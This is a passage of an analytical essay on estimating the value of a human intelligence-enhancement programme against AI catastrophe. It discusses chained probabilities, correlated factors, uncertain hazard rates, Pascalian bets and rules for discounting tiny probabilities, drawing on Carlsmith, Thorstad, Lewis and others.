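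He still thinks that breaking a forecast into steps is better than guessing the total. He says businesses make fairly good predictions this way about how many website visitors will buy something. But businesses can count how many visitors complete each step, and nobody can make similar counts for cryonics or strong enhancement.

People who skip the steps tend to make the opposite mistake. In the early 1970s the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time (a 48 percent chance of winning), to betting on one red from a bag that was half red (50 percent). But most preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red (52 percent).

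People tend to overestimate the probability that every event in a chain will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one of several alternatives will. Someone who hears the case for enhancement as a story may be too confident that every step will succeed, but may also give too little weight to the different ways enhanced people could help.

Counting those ways formally can lead to an overestimate. Suppose a supporter lists ten independent ways enhanced people might prevent a catastrophe, and gives each a 5 percent chance because a lower number would seem dismissive. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If each really has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is just under 10 percent.

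One way to check an estimate is to split a step into parts and see whether the product changes. In the standard example, s is 0.3. If the programme needs a technique that works, healthy children and a real gain of ten years, the probabilities of these three, each conditional on the ones before, must multiply to 0.3, as they would if each were about 0.67. A forecaster who instinctively gives each one 0.5 gets 0.125, so her estimates are inconsistent, though she can't tell from this which figure is wrong.

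### How multi-step forecasts about AI have fared

Carlsmith knew about these problems when he multiplied six premises to get a 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he restates the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and also in terms of how likely each premise is to be false. Both versions again give about 5 percent. Their agreement is weak support for the estimate, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He adds that an argument with very few premises can hide other conditions that must also be met.

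He considers the figure imprecise. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points to account for such cases.

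*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects answers from a dozen reviewers. Their overall risk estimates range from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). Kokotajlo's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Soares used three premises of his own instead. He argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so a long list of steps should make survival look unlikely.

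In the reviewers' answers, ignoring dependence roughly halves the estimate. Nine reviewers gave a usable figure for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11 percent.

The second figure is higher because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were often pessimistic about others. Four of the nine gave at least a 70 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Those four put the chance of AI disempowering humanity, given the earlier premises, at 82 percent on average, compared with 30 percent for the other five. A forecaster who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right should use the 11 percent figure, because it comes from multiplying each reviewer's own answers before averaging.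 Nearly three quarters of that figure comes from two reviewers, though, so it depends heavily on who took part.

In 2023, 21 superforecasters answered similar questions. Their median answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median for the whole argument was 1 percent. Multiplying the medians for each premise generally does not give the median for the whole argument, because the person with the middle answer to one question is seldom in the middle on all the others.

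Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the boldest estimate of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get a 0.4 percent chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave 60 percent to the invention of the necessary algorithms and 40 percent to a way for AI to learn faster than people do. Their lowest figure, 16 percent, was for running the equivalent of one human worker for less than $25 an hour. They gave 60 percent to cheap, capable robots and 46 percent to a huge expansion of chip and power production. The last five steps were avoiding serious delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. They judged each of these five steps more likely than not to succeed, but together the five cut the total by almost two thirds.

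The two software steps now look more likely than they did in 2023. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, is evidence for both. But even if both were certain, the probabilities of the ten steps would multiply to only 1.7 percent. It matters more whether progress on software should also raise the other probabilities. If AI learned faster than people, companies would have more reason to buy chips and build power stations, and AI could help engineers to lower running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that an AGI cannot speed up construction of the factories needed to create it, although less advanced AI might.

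The median answers from the 2026 expert panel imply at least a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043. The panel's AGI need not do physical work and can cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a stricter definition in their ten-step estimate. But even without their steps about robots and running costs, the other eight multiply to only about 4 percent. The panel could be wrong, but a gap this large suggests that the ten-step estimate is too low, even allowing for the different definitions.

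### Factors that rise and fall together

The factors in the case for enhancement are similarly linked. A forecaster can see the effect by imagining two equally likely worlds. In one, the biology of intelligence is easy to work with, so the programme will probably succeed and produce many people with very large gains. In the other, the biology is difficult, and even a successful programme produces only modest gains in a few people.

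| | s | m | s × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy biology | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Difficult biology | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The correct figure is 0.09, the average of the last column. A forecaster who multiplies the two averages in the bottom row, which match the standard example, gets 0.06 because they have forgotten that m is conditional on success. If the programme succeeds, the biology is five times as likely to be easy as difficult, so m should be 0.3.

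In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together:

average of (s × m) = average of s × average of m + covariance.

Here s is always 0.2 above or below its average, and m is always 0.15 above or below its own in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. If s were high when m was low, the covariance would be −0.03 and the answer would be 0.03, half the product of the averages.

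The danger from AI and the time available probably do move in opposite directions. Imagine that AI develops either fast or slowly, with equal probability. If it develops fast, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 and the chance that enhanced people are at work before AGI arrives is 0.01. If it develops slowly, the two chances are 0.1 and 0.5. The average chance of catastrophe is 0.5 and the average chance of being in time is 0.255, which multiply to about 0.13. But the chance that the world is heading for catastrophe and enhanced people arrive in time is

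0.5 × (0.9 × 0.01) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.03.

The careless answer is more than four times too high because it combines the danger of AI that develops fast with the time available only if AI develops slowly. If enhanced people arrive in time, AI has almost certainly developed slowly, and the chance of catastrophe is then about 12 percent rather than 50 percent.

W and c are linked in the same way. The expert panel's median estimates of the chance of a major AI catastrophe were 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, which can serve as rough values for c. If slow progress means a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, rapid progress means 20 percent, and the two are equally likely, then multiplying average W by average c gives an answer three times too high. Nearly all of W comes from the slow case, so the value of c used to multiply it should be close to 2 percent. That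 is well below one in six, the level at which enhancement stopped reducing risk in an earlier example.

Whether AGI still needs deep new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, affects both W and m. Suppose that if he is right, the hazard rate is 2 percent and m is only 0.05, because enhanced people might supply the missing ideas. If he is wrong, the rate is 20 percent and m is 0.35. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely has an average m of 0.2, as in the standard example. But if she multiplies that by her average W, the result is four times too high, because enhancement is most useful in the case where it almost certainly comes too late.

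The safest method is to describe a few possible worlds, multiply the factors within each, and average the results, weighted by how likely each world is. The forecaster can then judge, for example, how useful enhanced people would be if AGI needed new ideas, which is easier than judging m across every possible world at once.

### Averaging over an uncertain hazard rate

Besides dependence, uncertainty about the hazard rate is a reason to multiply before averaging. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 30 percent a year. W is 5.2 percent at the lower rate and practically zero at the higher one, so its average is 2.6 percent. If she averages the two rates first, she gets 17.5 percent a year, and the formula gives a W of only 0.04 percent. Averaging too early makes the programme look about 66 times less valuable.

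The mistake is so large because W does not change in proportion to the hazard rate. A steady rate of 17.5 percent leaves almost no chance of reaching year 40 without AGI. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 5 or 30 percent, the chance is much higher, because at 5 percent the world has about a one in eight chance of getting that far.

Averaging the rates first can also make W too large. At a steady rate, W is greatest when the rate is slightly above 2 percent a year. If a forecaster gives equal weight to rates of 0.5 and 4 percent, the average rate is 2.25 percent, which gives a W of 8.2 percent. Calculating W at each rate and then averaging gives the correct value of 5.3 percent. This is lower because AGI usually comes after year 50 at 0.5 percent a year and before year 40 at 4 percent.

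The other factors do not have this problem. Doubling s doubles the product, so someone who thinks s is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.6 can use the average, 0.325, as long as s does not depend on the other factors.

### Why a typical value misleads

Some forecasters summarise their uncertainty with a median, which can make a chain of probabilities look much less important than it is. A contest essay about AI risk illustrates this.

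In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of forums that discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's six premises. Multiplying his summary figures for the six answers gave an 18.7 percent chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe. He then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has found aliens. A computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each question, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half the results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher.

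A low probability at any step makes the whole product low, and later steps cannot raise it, since even a probability of 100 percent leaves the product unchanged. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. His headline estimate, 1.6 percent, is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. Calculating it exactly would mean converting each result into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back into a probability, but Bates used an approximation. Like a median, this kind of mean stays close to a typical result and is little affected by a few very high ones.

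The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results is just under 10 percent. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to each question also gives almost 10 percent. The random sampling therefore barely changed the expected risk, but it showed that most of that risk comes from a minority of very dangerous worlds, which a typical value leaves out.

An expected-value calculation has to include that minority. Suppose a donor thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 30 percent. In the standard example, the product is 1 in 650, 1 in 280,000 or 1 in 54 million, respectively. The average is about 1 in 1,900, nearly 150 times the median of 1 in 280,000. If 3,000 worlds each ran such a programme, 1,000 at each hazard rate, the programmes would prevent between one and two catastrophes in total. A donor who used the median would expect them to prevent about one hundredth of a catastrophe.

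The geometric mean is better used to combine several people's estimates of a single number, where it keeps one very high guess from dominating the result. But it is sensitive to very low guesses. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, his result rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. He also warns that his method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers depend on one another. Because it takes each answer from a different person, it loses any correlation between them, as averaging premise by premise did with Carlsmith's reviewers.

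Bates mainly advises spending more effort on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and for that the spread of possibilities matters as well as the average. The donor who is torn between hazard rates of 5 and 30 percent could learn a lot by waiting five years. AGI has an 83 percent chance of arriving in that time if the rate is 30 percent, but only a 23 percent chance if it is 5 percent. If AGI has not arrived by then, she should think the lower rate about 82 percent likely, and her estimated chance of AGI arriving between years 40 and 50 should about double, from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. But if the programme cannot start without her money, the wait would use up half of the ten years the programme was meant to gain.

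## Whether the product is a Pascalian bet

A Pascalian bet is a choice that people can justify only by multiplying a tiny, poorly grounded probability by an enormous stake. In the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, Pascal hands over his wallet for one chance in 10 quadrillion of a reward. The programme in the standard example has a far better chance of averting an existential catastrophe, but how much better depends on when AGI arrives and whose action we are evaluating. The last column of the table is for a donor who supplies one ten-thousandth of the effort, or $100,000 if the whole programme costs $1 billion.

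| Hazard rate | Whole programme | Donor of one ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| 10% a year | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 35 million |
| 20% a year | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 2.8 billion |
| 30% a year | 1 in 54 million | 1 in 540 billion |

The rows differ only in the hazard rate. The chance for one donor is 10,000 times smaller than for the whole programme. Two people can therefore agree about the biology and what enhanced people would do, but still disagree about whether the bet is Pascalian.

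Critics who call an argument Pascalian may mean that its probability is tiny, that nobody has evidence for the probability, that the argument works only with an astronomical stake, or that an equally plausible story supports the opposite conclusion. The mugger's offer has all four faults, but an argument can have one without the others.

### Ordinary risks of one in a million

Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a probability is one in a million or higher, because people routinely guard against such risks and consider this prudent. The whole programme's probability meets that threshold at hazard rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent, but not at 30. The donor's probability falls below it in every row. Lewis calls the threshold very conservative and does not claim that everything below it is Pascalian. Philosophers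 who would ignore small probabilities have proposed cut-offs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people who have learned to think with numbers can manage probabilities of 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they are more likely to confuse themselves than to learn anything.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill note in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet when cycling. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. The enhancement programme's chance is about 150 times as high at a 5 percent hazard rate, and about a third as high at 20 percent.

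Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individuals. Someone who gave $10,000 of that $1 billion would have a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. The closest everyday comparison they can find is fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people do it for that reason. Using their figures for driving, the $100,000 donor to enhancement is as likely to avert catastrophe as a driver is to die on a 77-mile trip if the hazard rate is 5 percent, or on a five-foot trip if it is 30 percent.

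The comparison with seatbelts has two weaknesses. A seatbelt takes a few seconds to fasten, so wearing one shows only that people will give up a few seconds to avoid a very small risk, not that they would, or should, give up $100,000. Drivers also face the risk far more often than anyone would run the enhancement programme. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers those 500 miles a thousand times, so her lifetime risk is about one in a thousand, which is a good reason to always wear a seatbelt.

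Lewis has examples that do better on cost. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airlines pay for designs and training that let pilots land safely on the other engine. Most pilots who skipped the training would never need it. But airlines run millions of flights, so they can expect some engines to fail.

Lewis's example of asteroids avoids both weaknesses. The chance of a "planet killer" hitting Earth is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet governments pay for telescopes to look for such objects and have tested ways to deflect them. Planetary defence is an expensive precaution against a single event that would affect everyone, as the enhancement programme would be. Lewis says that if planetary defence were too expensive, it would be because the expected benefit did not justify the price, not because one in a million is too small to consider.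 However, the asteroid estimate is based on a long record of impacts, and there is no similar record for estimating the chance that enhanced people would prevent an AI catastrophe.

### How much evidence supports the number

In a comment on Lewis's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that a probability, however small, isn't Pascalian if good evidence supports it. If a sound statistical model gave an asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, he would use that figure unadjusted. He thinks Pascalian probabilities are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

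The probabilities in the enhancement argument are partly made up. Forecasts support W, genetics and laboratory work support s, and experts have given estimates relevant to c, though they disagree widely. For m there are only arguments. If c could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, s from 0.05 to 0.6 and m from 0.01 to 0.5, the product at a 5 percent hazard rate would lie between 1 in 390,000 and 1 in 72. The 1 in 650 is therefore not very reliable, but even the bottom of this range is above Lewis's line. The donor's 1 in 6.5 million is the programme's 1 in 650 divided by 10,000, so it has exactly as much evidence behind it, even though it looks much shakier.

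Lewis replied to Chappell that he would rather allow for weak evidence by lowering the estimate. A sceptic who found the story outlandish might cut 1 in 650 to 1 in 6,500, but she would then have to treat 1 in 6,500 as her real opinion and act on it.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* goes further, arguing that evidence is usually too coarse to distinguish one very small probability from another, so it can be reasonable to treat a very improbable outcome as having no chance. This applies most clearly to the last row of the table, which relies on a 1 in 1.6 million chance that AGI won't arrive for 40 years, because no evidence about AI could support a number that precise.

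But coarse evidence also makes it hard to be certain of the hazard rate, and uncertainty about the rate raises the product. A forecaster who assigns a 99 percent chance to a rate of 30 percent and a 1 percent chance to a rate of 5 percent gets a product of about 1 in 65,000, more than 800 times the figure in the last row.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest risk estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers, distrusts this kind of reasoning. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit": someone gives a weakly supported claim a 1 percent chance and relies on the high stakes to make its expected value large. People could make countless dramatic claims about the future, and most of them exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who gives one of them a 1 percent chance has to argue for it.

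The forecaster can meet this demand for the hazard rate, since the expert panel's answers imply a rate of 2 or 3 percent for most of the century. She would have more trouble if the best she could say for c, s and m was that each must be at least 1 percent, because those minimums multiply to one in a million before she considers timing.

Another commenter on Lewis's post recommended watching which way an estimate moves. Suppose a debater claims that some disaster is 1 percent likely, and her opponent lowers this to 0.1 percent with one minute of argument and to 0.01 percent with another. If the opponent has five more equally good arguments, the audience should not settle on 0.01 percent just because time has run out. In the same way, adding three more factors cut Benson-Tilsen's estimate for enhancement from 3.2 percentage points to about 0.1, and a reader who expects to find further conditions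 of the same kind should lower the figure now.

### Whether an opposite story cancels it

Pascal has no more reason to believe the mugger than to believe in an unseen anti-mugger who will reward him ten times as much for keeping his wallet. The commenter who invented the anti-mugger suggests ignoring any argument that supports an action and its opposite equally well. Pascal's original wager, on the existence of God, has the same problem. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of a God of Atheism who hides himself to test people's scepticism and tortures anyone who believes in him.

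Greaves and MacAskill think work on AI safety is different because people do it to make AI safer. Such work could backfire, but they think it is too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

Enhancement is harder to defend on these grounds, because it affects AI only through what enhanced people choose to do. They could help avert a catastrophe, but they could also make one more likely by building AGI sooner. With c at 0.5, these two effects would cancel completely if enhanced people were as likely to cause a catastrophe in an otherwise safe world as to prevent one in an otherwise doomed world.

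However, there is evidence about both stories, unlike those of the mugger and the anti-mugger, so a forecaster can weigh them instead of assuming they cancel out. If doubts about harm lower her m from 0.2 to 0.04, as in an earlier example, the product at a 5 percent hazard rate falls from 1 in 650 to about 1 in 3,200. If help and harm balance exactly, the product is zero at every hazard rate. Raising the stake would not help, because a more valuable future increases the harm and the benefit in the same proportion.

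### Whether the case needs future generations

Some people who worry about AI think they can make their case without appealing to the far future. Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022) argues that a 1 percent chance of AI causing human extinction in his lifetime is enough to justify working on the problem, whatever one thinks about future generations. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* adds that if the case were made this way, critics would argue about whether everyone is likely to die soon, which matters more than whether anyone can predict the year 30,000.

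But Nanda's 1 percent is the probability of catastrophe, while the product is how much one programme reduces that probability. In the standard example, the product is smallest where the danger is greatest. At a 30 percent hazard rate, AGI is almost certain within 40 years and has an even chance of ending in catastrophe, but the programme has a 1 in 54 million chance of preventing it.

Calculating the cost per life saved is a fairer way to apply Nanda's idea. If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the programme would save about 12 million lives in expectation at a 5 percent hazard rate. At a total cost of $1 billion, that is about $80 a life. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Even without counting later generations, the programme would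 cost less per life than bed nets at hazard rates below about 16 percent. If it cost $10 billion, that limit would be lower, but the programme would still cost much less per life than bed nets at 5 percent.

Governments use a more generous standard than charities do. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which implies $10 million per life. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. At $10 million per life, the programme would pass even in the last row of the table, where it would cost about $6.7 million per life saved. But Jones considers a danger within two decades, and many of the people paying for the enhancement programme would be dead by year 40.

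A donor who assumes a 20 or 30 percent hazard rate and could buy bed nets instead can justify the programme only by counting future generations. How much they add to its value depends on how long humanity would last after surviving AI.

### What surviving one catastrophe is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should usually put a lower value on reducing it. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

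V = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth at most one extra century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next. Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent.

The product in the standard example is a reduction in percentage points, so its value depends on what humanity gains by getting through this century. That is *v* for the century itself plus V for the rest, which add up to *v* / *r*. With a 20 percent risk in every later century, survival is worth five centuries, and with 0.1 percent it is worth a thousand. If each century contains ten billion lives, the $1 billion programme would save lives at these prices:

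| Hazard rate | People alive at the time (8 billion lives) | 20% risk per century (50 billion lives) | 0.1% risk per century (10 trillion lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $80 | $13 | 6 cents |
| 10% a year | $430 | $70 | 35 cents |
| 20% a year | $35,000 | $5,600 | $28 |
| 30% a year | $6.7 million | $1.1 million | $5,400 |

Thorstad's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for the programme at hazard rates of 5 or 10 percent, where the programme is already cheap. At 20 percent, the programme is about as good as bed nets if the future stays dangerous. At 30 percent, the future would have to last roughly a thousand centuries for the programme to match bed nets.

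Thorstad agrees that survival would be worth far more if the danger soon fell to a very low level and stayed there, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. He compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. The second will be in danger for a year, so she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time she has. In his model, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, but less than half a century if it lasts for 20 centuries.

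He doubts that the danger will drop that far. People often hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds that they seldom explain how. Uniting all countries, for example, might make governments care about the whole world's population instead of just their own. But some countries already contain at least a twentieth of that population, so their governments would have at most 20 times as much reason to act, and he thinks the argument needs a much larger change.

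Thorstad mentions AI only in a footnote to this discussion, and readers of a summary by Harris complained that AI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. A safe AGI might well protect humanity from other dangers. Enhanced people might too, but the world would have them by year 50 even without the programme, so the programme mainly adds a better chance of reaching year 50.

Vasco Grilo raises a different doubt about the stake. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), he argues that preventing extinction now may mostly lead to futures that are only slightly better, such as humanity dying out a little later. He compares this to a pen that disappears from his desk, which is probably somewhere in his home and not in another country. A commenter replied with the example of a young man stranded on an island, whose only hope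 is a dangerous week on a raft. If he survives the week, he can expect to live for decades.

If enhanced people solved alignment, humanity might be like the young man after he reaches port. If they only delayed AGI by a few years, the same danger would return, and a forecaster who counted the delay as a rescue would have set m too high.

Supporters can always make the stake larger by allowing a small chance of an immense future. Thorstad grants that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis is true can be enough to give reducing existential risk astronomical value. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that humanity lasts a billion centuries adds a thousand centuries to the expected length of its future. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, considers a future with 10⁵² happy people,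 which would make almost any reduction in risk look worthwhile.

This raises Pascal's problem again because the stake is so large, even when the programme has a respectable chance of success. A supporter can leave such futures out of the argument if the hazard rate is 5 percent, but at 30 percent a donor comparing the programme with bed nets has little else to rely on.

### Backing an unlikely way out

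Benson-Tilsen has an argument for enhancement that doesn't depend on the exact size of the product. A card player who is losing badly should "play to her outs", meaning the few cards that could still win her the game, instead of making safe moves that only delay her loss. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, and that enhancement is one of the few things that could succeed, even if it may be unlikely to. He compares asking today's researchers to solve alignment in 15 years to asking the ancient Greeks to get to the Moon in 15 years, and argues that a pause would be wasted if nobody used it to work on a lasting solution.

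He also argues that donors neglect human enhancement. He asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up enhancement. When donors each pick the most important field without looking at what others are funding, they overfund that field and underfund the rest. He thinks this is a mistake even if they are right that AGI is coming soon.

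How far this helps enhancement again depends on timing. If each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of progress to a field, the third enhancement researcher contributes roughly 1,000 times as much to enhancement as the 3,000th safety researcher contributes to safety. But safety research can help whenever AGI arrives, while enhancement helps only if AGI takes at least 40 years. At a 5 percent annual hazard rate, the chance of that is about one in eight, so if the fields are otherwise equally promising, the enhancement researcher's expected contribution is still more than 100 times as large. At 20 percent, the chance is 1 in 7,500, and the safety researcher's expected contribution is larger.

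Even if enhancement is the best way to reduce the danger from AI, it may not be worth the money. Unlike a card player, who can only use her cards to play the hand, a donor can spend her money on something other than AI. If the hazard rate were 30 percent and every rival AI project had a one-in-a-billion chance of working, enhancement would be nearly 19 times better than its rivals. For the same money, bed nets would still save more than 1,000 times as many of the people alive at the time as enhancement would.

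Playing to outs also encourages people to plan as though the unlikely condition will be met. At a 20 percent hazard rate, someone who assumes that AGI won't arrive before year 40 gets a product of 1 in 37. The assumption is safe when she is comparing two projects that would both be useless otherwise, because it raises their estimated values by the same proportion. To decide whether either is worth funding, she has to multiply by the 1 in 7,500 chance that AGI takes that long, which brings the product back to 1 in 280,000.

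## Applying rules that ignore tiny probabilities or cap value

Someone who thinks one chance in 280,000 is too small to act on needs a rule that ignores it without also ruling out seatbelts and safer jet engines. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of rule. Probability discounting treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bounded utility keeps every probability but limits how much any outcome can count. Either can justify refusing to pay in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, but they lead to quite different conclusions about enhancement.

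### How small is too small

Probability discounting began as an answer to the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to her expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the game, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very improbable cases as impossible.

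Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the same idea, because people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor or close to death. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes one of Monton's examples. Someone with 1,000 days to live can stake 999 of them on a coin-tossing game that pays in days instead of dollars and stops after 999 tosses. Her expected winnings equal her stake, but she has a seven in eight chance of ending up with fewer than ten days to live.

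*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) explains where the best-known thresholds come from. The French naturalist Buffon ignored anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. He thinks each person may choose a threshold, within reason.

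Buffon's argument depends on his choice to measure the risk over a single day. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6 percent chance of dying within the year, and reasonable people do prepare for that kind of risk by making wills.

The whole enhancement programme passes Buffon's threshold at hazard rates of 5 and 10 percent and fails it at 20 and 30. The results are the same under Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, because the programme's probability at the 20 percent rate is 1 in 280,000, about half the threshold. The two thresholds give different results only at rates between about 13 and 19 percent. The programme passes Monton's threshold at all four rates.

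A single donor does much worse. If the programme costs $1 billion and her chance of making a difference is proportional to her share of the cost, these are the smallest donations that reach each threshold:

| Hazard rate | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $65 million | $4.5 million | less than a cent |
| 10% a year | $350 million | $24 million | less than a cent |
| 20% a year | none is enough | none is enough | 14 cents |
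| 30% a year | none is enough | none is enough | $27 |

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can also move the programme across a threshold. For the forecaster who was 99 percent sure of a 30 percent rate and gave a 1 percent chance to a 5 percent rate, the product was about 1 in 65,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's.

### Outcomes, states and tails

These verdicts depend on applying the threshold to the product. The product is the difference between the chance of catastrophe without the programme and the chance with it, and both chances can be large. If the chance is 50 percent without the programme, the programme lowers it to about 49.85 percent at a 5 percent hazard rate, and to 49.999998 percent at a 30 percent rate. Whether someone who ignores tiny probabilities may ignore this difference depends on whether she applies the threshold to the difference itself or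 to the two chances.

Under what Kosonen calls naive discounting, a decision-maker ignores every outcome whose probability is below her threshold, scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 100 percent, and then maximises expected utility. If she divides the future into catastrophe and survival, she ignores neither, so she counts the programme's full benefit even at a 30 percent hazard rate.

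She could just as easily ignore the danger altogether. At a 5 percent hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe between year 40 and year 50 is about 2.6 percent. If she treats a catastrophe beginning in each hour of that decade as a separate possibility, each has a chance of about 1 in 3.4 million. This is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so she ignores them all.

Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as one whenever a person has no preference between them. This does not solve the problem, because an extra hour of human history is worth something, so a catastrophe at three o'clock is slightly better than one at two.

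Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payout is so unlikely that a naive discounter would ignore them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes one solution, which is to group outcomes before discounting. That works for Pruss's game, but somebody has to choose the groups, and for the catastrophes one choice leaves a danger of 2.6 percent while another leaves none.

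State discounting is closer to what most critics probably have in mind. A donor considers three possible states of the world: one where catastrophe happens whatever she does, one where it never happens, and one where her donation determines whether it happens. If the probability of the third state is below her threshold, she ignores it. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. She imagines a donor, Shivani, whose $10,000 would either have a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe or save about two lives if spent on bed nets. If Shivani ignores the 1 in 10 billion chance, she should buy the bed nets, however many lives the future might hold.

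Enhancement is more complicated because a donor's money could also cause a catastrophe. In the earlier case, enhanced people rescue 35 percent of doomed worlds and ruin 15 percent of safe ones, the hazard rate is 10 percent, and the donor pays a quarter of the cost. Her money has about a 1 in 7,900 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 18,500 chance of causing one. Buffon's threshold is between the two, so if she applied it to each chance separately, she would count the benefit and ignore the harm. If she subtracted the chance of harm first, the net chance would be about 1 in 14,000, and she would ignore that too.

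*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) describes a version of ignoring tiny probabilities that does not depend on how finely anyone divides the possibilities. In tail discounting, a person ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and trims a slice from each end. The total probability of each slice equals her threshold, and she uses the trimmed outcomes only to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into separate possibilities for each hour it could occur does not change its place in the ranking.

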